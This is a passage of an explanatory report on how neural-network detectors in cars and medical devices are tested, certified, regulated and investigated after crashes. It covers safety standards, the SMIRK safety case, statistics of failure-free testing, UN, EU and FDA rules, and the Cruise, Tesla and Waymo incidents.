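The next step is to edit the surfboard out of the recorded frame and run the detector again. Edits to random patches of the same size can serve as a control, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues. If the score rises to 0.73 without the surfboard and stays near 0.41 after the other edits, the surfboard lowered the score in that frame. If the score stays at 0.41 without the surfboard, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the heatmap looked clear.

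One frame doesn't establish a general weakness. The engineer needs pictures of many people with and without surfboards, and of people carrying ladders, doors and large paintings, to find out whether the problem is surfboards or anything flat that hides an arm.

None of these tests shows why the network learned to respond this way. The obvious hypothesis is that the training data included too few people carrying boards, but the engineer can test it only by changing the data and retraining several times, because each run starts from random weights. Zech and colleagues did something similar with their five training sets, which makes their conclusion about hospitals more convincing than any heatmap could have.

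## Certifying a system whose reasoning cannot be read

Retraining a network several times may show why it learned to make certain errors, but the officials who approve cars and medical devices rarely have results from such experiments. They must decide in advance whether a network will be safe enough, often without knowing why it made its past errors. The usual process for approving safety software helps little, because it relies on people being able to read the program.

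### Tracing a requirement to code

Suppose a carmaker sets this requirement: "If the pedestrian score is at least 0.5 in three consecutive frames, command full braking within 50 milliseconds." A programmer writes perhaps ten lines of code for it and records which requirement they serve. A tester then checks that three consecutive scores of 0.5 trigger the brakes and that scores of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.5 do not. A tool records which lines and branches the tests ran. If the tests missed a line, the tester writes another test. If a line serves no requirement, the programmer has to justify or delete it. An assessor can trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any line of code to the reason it exists.

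This method can't show whether a requirement is sensible. Uber's one-second suppression of braking might have passed, because the software did what Uber had specified. But an assessor could at least have read the rule and objected to it.

The method fails one step earlier, where the network computes the pedestrian score, because "detect pedestrians" has no complete specification. Engineers have to decide whether it covers a child on an adult's shoulders, a person lying in the road, a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a van, or a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. They can settle each case as they think of it, but if they could write a rule that settled every image, they wouldn't need a trained network. In practice, the labelled training images serve as the specification, including any gaps and mistakes in them.

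No part of the network implements the requirement either. The weights that help to score pedestrians also help to score bicycles and lamp posts, so an assessor can't point to the ones responsible. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help, because an ordinary detector does nearly the same multiplications and additions on every frame. One photograph of an empty road would run almost all of its code. Some researchers instead count how many of the network's units a set of tests activates, but the units don't correspond to requirements.

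### Standards for faults and for systems that work as designed

The car industry's main standard for electronic safety, ISO 26262, covers hazards that come from faults, such as a broken camera cable or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. A higher rating requires stricter development and testing. Cars with neural networks can have these faults too, so they still need the standard. But it does not cover a detector that misses a pedestrian while every part of the car is working as designed.

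ISO 21448 was written for that kind of hazard. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger harmful behaviour, test the car in them, change the design where necessary and repeat. They also search for hazardous situations that nobody has thought of yet. A pedestrian wearing reflective strips on the joints was probably one of these until someone tested it. The engineers stop when they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and that judgement includes an estimate of how often the car will meet situations that are still unknown.

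ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it derive the requirements for an AI component from the hazards of the whole vehicle, and treat choosing, labelling and checking data as safety work. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists many hazards that the argument must address and calls for an independent assessor to look for weaknesses, but it sets no pass mark. All four standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them.

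### A safety case for pedestrian detection

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the neural network in SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Its radar detects an object ahead, and a YOLO detector decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. A separate check, called a safety cage, rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

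The main requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues turned this into measurable targets. Within 50 metres, the network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. Within 80 metres, it may produce at most one false positive per 1,000 images, and in 99% of five-frame sequences it must not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame.

These targets are testable, but they don't follow from the requirement. The team adapted them from earlier work on detecting pedestrians at crossings and took one accuracy figure from an example in the guidance it was using. The targets also leave gaps, since a detector could meet the sequence target while missing a certain kind of pedestrian in every frame, if such people appeared in fewer than 1% of sequences.

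The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than needless braking but much easier to control, because the driver can still brake, whereas nobody can counteract needless braking in time. False alarms could therefore face stricter requirements than missed pedestrians under a scheme like that of ISO 26262. Relying on the driver is risky, as the Tempe crash showed, and impossible in a driverless car.

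Even for this simple system, the method Borg and colleagues followed required 34 separate documents, datasets and other items. The table outlines a much shorter case for a driverless car. The overall claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians on city streets, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car can stop if it detects a pedestrian at least 22 metres away | Braking tests on wet and dry roads |
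| The detector finds the pedestrians in the test early enough | Miss rates per encounter, separately for children, wheelchair users and other groups |
| The test resembles the streets where the car will drive | Comparison of the test images with recordings from those streets |
| **The detector will do as well on new pedestrians as on those in the test (weakened by opacity)** | Number and variety of the tests, and searches for shortcuts |
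| If the detector misses someone, another safeguard will usually prevent a collision | Tests of a separate radar brake with the detector switched off |
| The company will notice if misses become more common in use | Monitoring plan and trial runs |

An engineer can read the ten lines of braking code and show that they treat three scores of 0.7 the same as three scores of 0.6, so one test can stand for many others. Nobody can read a network to find out which pedestrians it treats alike, and two men in similar coats may get very different scores. The claim about new pedestrians therefore depends on testing a large and varied sample. An earlier study that Borg and colleagues cite leaves open how to decide when a safety case has covered such a concern well enough.

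A company can compensate by relying more on the backup. A radar brake that responds to any solid object in the car's path doesn't have to identify pedestrians, and an assessor can check its rules in the ordinary way. Such a brake will have its own weaknesses, including false alarms.

### How much failure-free testing can show

If testing has to carry so much of the argument, how much is enough? Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that satisfies

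(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that driverless cars kill no more than that, a company would have to drive them 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

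Pedestrian deaths are rarer, so measuring their rate takes more driving. Americans now drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and roughly 7,000 pedestrians die, or about 0.21 deaths per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians (SMIRK's target) | About 42 pedestrians |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles (US average, 2013) | 3.9 million miles |
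| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (US average, 2013) | 275 million miles |
| At most 0.21 pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles (approximate current US average) | 1.4 billion miles |

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are about a fifth of the distance in the last row. A fleet that killed pedestrians at the average US rate would have a 56% chance of driving as far as Waymo has without killing one, so driving that distance without a pedestrian death would show little about the fleet's death rate. Pedestrian deaths per mile may well be higher on the city streets where Waymo operates, which would reduce the distance needed.

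The zero-failure test is also hard to pass. A car as safe as the 2013 average would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car with a tenth of that death rate would pass about 74% of the time. If one person dies during the test, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 and the required distance rises to 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than setting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars. By their method, showing that a car with a 20% lower death rate is safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. They concluded that companies can't establish that the cars are safe by test driving alone before selling them.

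The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble later use. A million miles driven in sunny Phoenix are weak evidence of how a car will perform in Boston snow. The rule also assumes that failures are independent, so ten frames of the same man don't count as ten trials. Simulators can easily supply millions of trials, but the resulting bound applies only to the failure rate in simulation. Borg and colleagues found that artificial images were especially weak as examples of things that are *not* pedestrians, because a simulator contains only the objects someone has put in it.

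Companies most often break the assumption that the software stays the same. Strictly, each update restarts the count of miles. If a fleet drives 20 million miles between updates without a death, those miles show only that the latest version causes fewer than 15 deaths per 100 million miles, which is well over ten times the human rate. In practice, successive versions usually behave alike in most situations, so some of the old evidence still applies, but somebody has to judge how much. An engineer can often trace which functions are affected by a change to ordinary code, but retraining can alter every weight in a network, so the company has to test the network again to find out how its behavior changed.

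### What present law requires

The main laws on vehicles and medical devices require performance evidence and records to very different degrees. None makes approval generally depend on explaining why a network produced a particular output.

| Rules | Approval before sale | Performance evidence | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle law | No, the maker certifies its own vehicles | Only what general vehicle standards require | Reports of certain crashes |
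| UN rules on automated driving (2026) | Yes, in countries that apply the binding version | Safety case, with simulation, track and road tests | Data recorder in the car, and reports from use |
| EU approval of automated driving (2022) | Yes | Official tests and the maker's own evidence | Reports from use |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (duties postponed) | Yes, for many regulated products | Accuracy and robustness | Automatic logs and technical documents |
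| FDA rules on medical devices | Yes, for most image classifiers | Test results, often compared with an earlier device | Reports of malfunctions and injuries |

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and no official approves them first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate later and require a recall. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force in May 2026.

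After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate it. NHTSA (2020) declined and kept the assessments voluntary, replying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information. The lack of consensus was a real difficulty, but keeping the assessments voluntary left each company to decide how much to disclose, as Uber had done before the crash.

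The UN rules, adopted on 24 June 2026, provide a common way to evaluate these systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test methods, evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk, a data recorder, and continued monitoring once the cars are in use. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports a co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

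This approach suits a system with no complete specification, but it gives the assessor wide discretion. A fixed test would be easier to apply but also easier to game, as with the standard dummies that always wear black shirts and blue trousers. In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental think tank, recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising their test scenarios so that manufacturers can't design for a known list.

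The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements with different legal effects. Under the 1958 agreement, which the EU, Japan and others apply, countries accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which gives them a template that each may adopt or decline. If the United States can't incorporate the template, it is expected only to notify the UN forum in writing and give the reason, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). UN News reported that the rules would take effect about a month after adoption, but a UN official told AFP that he expected January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. January is more plausible for the binding version under the 1958 agreement, since governments normally get six months to object.

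The rules don't cover driver assistance, even when it uses a similar detector. A separate UN rule, available on EUR-Lex, leaves the driver of an assisted car responsible and recognises that relying too much on the system could be dangerous. A company can therefore avoid a full safety case by selling its system as assistance, even though the driver may be no more attentive than Uber's operator was.

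The EU already had an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has since been amended, includes "false/missed detection" and conditions such as fog, rain and shadows in its definition of operational safety. A car can therefore fail on safety even if none of its parts is faulty, much as under ISO 21448. The manufacturer must describe the software's structure, its safety concept and how it chose its test scenarios. An identification number also ties the approval to particular software, so the authority can tell when that software has changed.

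The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an *overall* level of risk higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in comparable situations. Read literally, this would let a car pass even if it was more dangerous to children, as long as it was safer for enough other people. ITF recommends supplementing such comparisons by checking how the risk is distributed, which would close this gap.

The EU AI Act adds little for cars, because it leaves vehicles mostly to vehicle law and only requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules. It matters more for medicine, because its high-risk category, as passed in 2024, includes AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, state the system's accuracy and make human oversight possible. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus,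 took effect in July 2026 and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers listed uses such as hiring and credit, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device. Where the right applies, it concerns the AI's role in the decision, which a hospital or bank could often describe without knowing what the network had relied on.

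In the United States, most medical image classifiers reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* that most cleared AI products for radiotherapy do limited tasks, such as outlining organs, where testers can measure performance and a person can easily check the result. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that makers describe the model and its data and report performance for relevant groups of patients, but it didn't ask them to show why the model reached each result.

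A company whose software will change can also submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA agrees, the company can release those changes without a new application. A plan might allow a company to retrain a chest X-ray classifier on images from new scanners, provided its sensitivity stayed above 90% in every age group. This is a sensible response to the problem of resetting the count at each update. But if the company tries ten versions on the same test images and releases the best, some of the apparent improvement will be luck, so the plan should also require new test images.

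### Should approval depend on explanations?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring that people be able to follow a medical system's reasoning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still not fully understood, but trials showed that both drugs helped. Plausible theories about mechanisms, on the other hand, have often led doctors to use treatments that turned out not to work. London concluded that regulators should insist on careful validation for a specific use, and shouldn't favour a less accurate system just because people can follow its reasoning.

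In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly argued that present methods can't reliably show whether an individual decision is right, and may give doctors false confidence. They thought explanations were more useful to developers and auditors, who can look for patterns across many cases. The experiments with biased AI support their argument, since heatmaps restored at most a small part of the accuracy that clinicians had lost.

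The usual reply is that validation covers only the conditions tested. A pneumonia classifier can pass a large trial at one hospital because it has learned to recognise that hospital's scanners. The comparison with drugs also has limits. An aspirin tablet has the same chemistry in every hospital, but a classifier may perform differently at each one and change with software updates. Drug regulators also normally require randomised trials, whereas many AI devices reach the market with much weaker evidence. When scientists learn how a drug works, they can predict dangerous combinations that no trial included. Similarly, a hospital that knew its classifier relied on chest drains could predict that it would fail on patients without one.

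ITF recommends that AI driving systems be able to explain how specific inputs led to specific decisions, and says this "ensures that identified risks do not resurface". That claim is too strong, because an explanation may help an engineer find a weakness, but only further tests can show that the weakness has gone. A company could also easily satisfy a legal duty to explain with poor evidence. It could attach a heatmap to every decision, even though some heatmaps hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

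An explanation requirement could also lead to deaths if it forced companies to use simpler models. Suppose a readable classifier finds 88% of cancers and an opaque one finds 90%. Among 10,000 patients with cancer, the readable model misses 200 more. Requiring the readable model would be worthwhile only if reading it helped prevent at least 200 misses that validation would have overlooked. This objection doesn't apply where a readable model is just as accurate, and a regulator could then reasonably ask a company why it hadn't used one.

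The case that London and Ghassemi and colleagues make against requiring an explanation of every decision is stronger than the reply to it. But the reply shows that even an accuracy figure from a large trial isn't enough. Regulators could ask makers to search for shortcuts, to test suspected shortcuts by changing the image features involved, and to report miss rates for the groups most likely to reveal them. They could then limit approval to the hospitals, roads and weather that the evidence covers.

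## Investigating an accident when the model cannot explain itself

An approved car can still hit someone, and investigators must then work backwards from the injury to the error. They can do much of this without understanding the neural network, provided they have the right records. In Tempe, the NTSB could read Uber's labels and predicted paths from a log. Other investigators have had fewer records, because the software produced no such log or the company kept it private.

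### Saving the evidence

Evidence from a car can disappear quickly. An uncompressed colour frame of 1,000 by 600 pixels takes up 1.8 megabytes, so eight cameras recording ten frames a second would fill about 520 gigabytes an hour. Cars therefore tend to overwrite most of what they record and save only the period around an event such as a collision. If the software doesn't register the collision, it may not save any of the recording.

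Investigators also need the software that processed the data: the network's weights, the thresholds, the map, the calibration of each sensor and all other settings, as they were at the moment of the crash. A version number may not be enough, since two cars with the same number can have different cameras or maps. An overnight update can replace the software, so somebody has to copy it first. Investigators can then compute a *hash* of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

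Investigators need to take even more care with an end-to-end system, because it may carry information from earlier frames forward in its internal numbers. If it does, they can't recreate the state the network was in from a recording that starts one second before the crash.

If the company withholds its data, outsiders have to rely on skid marks, bystanders' videos and the *event data recorder*, a device in most modern cars that stores speed and pedal use for the last few seconds before a crash. These can show that a car didn't brake, but not whether its software had detected anyone.

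### Finding where the error began

Investigators next put the data from all the devices on one timeline. The clocks in the cameras, radar and brakes may differ slightly, and at 45 mph an error of 0.1 seconds shifts the car's estimated position by 2 metres. Investigators can align the clocks using an event that several devices recorded, such as the impact.

In a modular system, investigators then compare the output of each stage with what was there. For the man with the surfboard, they would start with the camera image and work forward to the braking command. The first wrong output shows where to start looking. They still have to check the later stages, because one of those might have caused the crash even if the detector had worked perfectly.

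For an end-to-end system, the timeline may show when the car's path became dangerous but not whether the network failed to detect the man or detected him and wrongly predicted his movement.

A company's summary is less informative than the log. For example, "The system detected the pedestrian" could mean that it detected him in fifty frames or in one.

### Replaying the drive

Investigators should first replay the recorded data through the unaltered software. If the original mistake doesn't recur, something is missing from the record, such as frames the car's computer may have skipped because it was overloaded. Once the mistake recurs, they can change one factor at a time, such as the threshold, the map or the surfboard.

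Investigators can also replace one stage's output with the correct answer. If the car still hits the man when the planner receives a perfect bounding box for him in every frame, a better detector wouldn't have saved him.

Changing one factor at a time can mislead investigators when either of two faults could have caused the crash alone. Suppose a car brakes only for objects that score at least 0.5 and stay tracked for three frames. It hits a man who scored 0.41, and a separate tracking fault would have dropped him after two frames. Correcting only one of these faults would not have made the car brake. An investigator who tried only single changes would wrongly rule out both faults, so investigators also need to test changes in pairs.

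A replay is also accurate only until the altered software drives differently from the original. If it brakes earlier, for example, the car would have been somewhere else from then on, and the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have seen. Investigators have to simulate the rest, with assumptions about how everyone nearby would have reacted.

Replay works on end-to-end systems too, because it needs only inputs and outputs. An engineer can edit the man out of the recording and see whether the path changes, but can't correct one stage at a time. Outsiders without the data or the software can't do this. They can buy the same model of car and stage the scene with a dummy, but that car may run newer software.

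The last task is to find out why the design let the error cause harm. The evidence is in risk assessments, test results, emails and reports of earlier near misses. Investigators need these documents whatever kind of network the car uses, and a company that withholds them can hide its own part in the crash.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

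Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed what the company had told officials. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two reports' timelines and criticises the car's design. The table gives the main events, timed from the moment Cruise's car touched the pedestrian.

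| Seconds | Event | Speed of Cruise's car (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15.0 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 6.55 metres ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer | 19.1 |
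| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph | Rising from 0 |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The recognition software had worked well at first. It classified the woman as a pedestrian 38 seconds before the contact and tracked her until after the Nissan hit her. By 4.8 seconds before the contact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the car's path, not whether they might hit each other. The first shortcoming was therefore in how Cruise's software used a prediction, and an engineer could describe it without explaining any network's weights.

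Exponent thought a reasonable human driver in the Cruise car's position probably couldn't have avoided the pedestrian. Drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from the car's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but the Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before Cruise's car did.

A computer can respond faster. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had ordered braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. Koopman concludes that stopping in time was physically possible. That is correct, but the software would have had to detect her and respond instantly.

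There is a better case for saying that the car should have braked when the Nissan hit her. Judging by the recorded speeds, it was then about 23 metres from the place where it later struck her. To stop in that distance from 7.9 metres per second (17.6 mph), it needed a deceleration of only

*v*² / 2*d* = 7.9² / (2 × 23) ≈ 1.4 m/s²

which is gentle braking. Yet Exponent also wrote that the contact might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own figure of 0.78 seconds, unless it assumed a long delay before the car responded. The explanation may be in the section just before its stopping-distance calculation, which is blacked out.

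Koopman also criticises the car for accelerating while the woman was crossing its lane. It sped up by 8 mph in those 2.6 seconds because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. If the car had slowed down, it would have been further back when the Nissan hit her.

### Why the car drove on

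After the Nissan hit the woman, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently, and it last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the self-driving car hit her. The car braked because it had detected that something occupied the space ahead.

A separate collision-detection system then used the latest tracking data to determine which part of the car had hit her. The lidar sensors could detect little so close to the car, and only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in their view. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

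After a frontal impact of this kind, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact, its rules required it to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software tried to move the car further over.

Exponent's account of these rules lets us work out the effect of changing one factor at a time. Exponent says it used documents, interviews and a frame-by-frame review, but it does not mention a replay through altered software, so the answers below are deductions, not test results.

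| If only this had been different | Would the car have dragged her? |
|---|---|
| The software had labelled her "pedestrian" throughout | Yes, if it still placed her at the side |
| The software had recorded a frontal impact | No, it would have made an emergency stop |
| The map had shown the lane's edge correctly | Probably not, since the car was already in an acceptable place |
| The car had waited for a remote operator | Probably not, if the operator had looked at the video |

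The lost label in the first row made no difference to the dragging, unlike the changing labels that did so much harm in Tempe. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but by its own description, correcting either one would probably have kept the car still.

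The blocked view is a good explanation for why the software misplaced her, and no one had to interpret a neural network to find it. It is less clear why the software briefly detected her feet and lower legs but never classified or tracked them, since they were visible to the left side camera the whole time she was under the car. Its training images may have contained few people in that position, but this is a guess.

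Koopman puts more weight on the rule that let the car move at all after hitting something it presumed to be a person. Remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within about 5 seconds, but it had started moving again less than 2 seconds after the collision. He argues that it should have waited for them. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the road quickly because of complaints about its stalled cars blocking traffic.

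His argument is convincing, because waiting would have protected her from both known faults and from others that nobody had found. Even Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. Otherwise, it could have dragged her up to 100 feet.

### What Cruise left out

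The public version of Exponent's report omits the hardware and software versions. It also omits two sections that take up about 15 of the 86 pages, including their titles. Judging by their position in the report, these sections probably describe what the software registered just before the contact and during the dragging. Outsiders can read the conclusion about the side impact but can't check most of the data behind it.

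Exponent inspected the car and reviewed its data frame by frame, but Cruise supplied the data, and the consultants could not guarantee that the data were complete. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. He also found no mention of a systematic effort to preserve the car's configuration and the communication logs, beyond downloading data from the car.

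Officials had a bigger problem at first, because Cruise did not tell them plainly about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew of it before the company met state and federal regulators on 3 October. In those meetings, Cruise played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging. In three of them, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA after one day and after ten days. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 2 November, when it also recalled 950 cars.

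The law firm concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It had interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but none of the regulators. Cruise accepted the firm's conclusions and acknowledged that it had breached the regulators' trust. In November 2024, the US Justice Department announced that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

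The first recordings the car sent to remote staff were also incomplete. It sent a 3-second clip and then a 14-second one, and Koopman notes that neither included the dragging. Someone with only those clips could have reconstructed the collision accurately without learning that the car had moved again.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is, despite its name, a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. It relies on cameras alone. Glare, fog or dust can impair them, so Tesla added a *degradation detection system* that is meant to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether that system works.

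NHTSA says it opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that one of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

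In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The failure to warn matters as much as the missed vehicle, because the driver is the backup. Without a warning, the driver may assume that the cameras are working properly and not take over.

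The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report seven months later and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. When the engineering analysis opened, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which is weaker than saying it would have prevented them. It apparently would not have changed the other six.

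The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period.

If a company searched its records only for drives that the car had marked as "poor visibility", it would miss the crashes that matter most here, those where the software didn't detect the problem. NHTSA's definition can include these crashes because it also covers cases where a later assessment found poor visibility or the customer alleged it.

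In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA required Tesla to provide further information about each crash. Tesla must give the FSD and firmware versions, the speed at impact, every visibility warning during the drive, and the time between the last warning and the crash. It must also list and provide the vehicle's videos and logs, drawings of the path FSD had planned, and a reconstruction of what the driver's screen would have shown.

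The drawings of the planned path are important for an end-to-end design like Tesla's. NHTSA's finding that FSD "lost track of" vehicles suggests that some record of detected objects exists, but that record may not show what determined the path.

NHTSA also asks whether a newer method of processing camera signals, called direct photon counting, would have improved detection in each crash. If Tesla can't say, it has to explain why. Replaying the unprocessed camera data with the newer method would be the natural way to find out, if Tesla has kept that data.

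The agency also asked about the balance between missed hazards and false alarms. Tesla must provide the thresholds its visibility software uses, its counts of correct and incorrect warnings, and the number of training examples with fog, glare and dust. It must also describe any changes it made to reduce needless braking, and whether they led to more misses. The agency wants to know why Tesla changed one visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024.

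NHTSA is also looking into Tesla's decisions. Tesla had already handed over an internal document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the related emails, meeting notes and tests. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026, and failing to respond fully could cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

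Outsiders can follow little of this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the agency's page for the investigation had 55 documents, nearly all of which were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. The agency receives the unredacted files, so its engineers may know much more than the public, but independent researchers can't check their reasoning or look for anything they missed.

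Single crashes raise the same difficulty. A Tesla Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri, and its driver died. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* that Tesla's redacted filing shows driver assistance was engaged. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish what the software detected or whether the software caused the crash.

### Crashes with other possible causes

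In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a parked SUV. Waymo said its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Based on its own model, Waymo also said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If Waymo's account is right, the recognition software worked. The car's speed before braking then matters more, since children were arriving at the school. Braking equally hard over a given distance reduces the *square* of the speed by a fixed amount, here at least 17² − 6² = 253 with speeds in mph. A car travelling at √253, or about 16 mph, would therefore have stopped before reaching the child if it had braked just as hard from the same place. The comparison with a human driver also depends on how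 fast that driver would have approached the school. Both the detection time and the comparison are Waymo's claims, and NHTSA opened an investigation into, among other things, whether the car was cautious enough.

In a 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, data showed that the driver had floored the accelerator. In most driver-assistance systems, pressing the pedal overrides the software's control of speed, so even perfect recognition might not have prevented the crash. An investigator would still want to know whether the car warned the driver or tried to brake.

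A record that driver assistance was "engaged" can mislead. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Clute, Texas, in which Tesla's report listed driver assistance as "verified engaged" at 104 mph, while the police called it a medical episode. Both could be true, so investigators need separate records of the pedal position and the software's speed command to work out what happened.

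### A missed tumour in a hospital

Replaying a medical classifier's decision should be much easier than replaying a drive, because there is often just one image and one score, with no clocks to align and no moving car. But a hospital may not keep the image, the score and the software version together, which makes replay harder.

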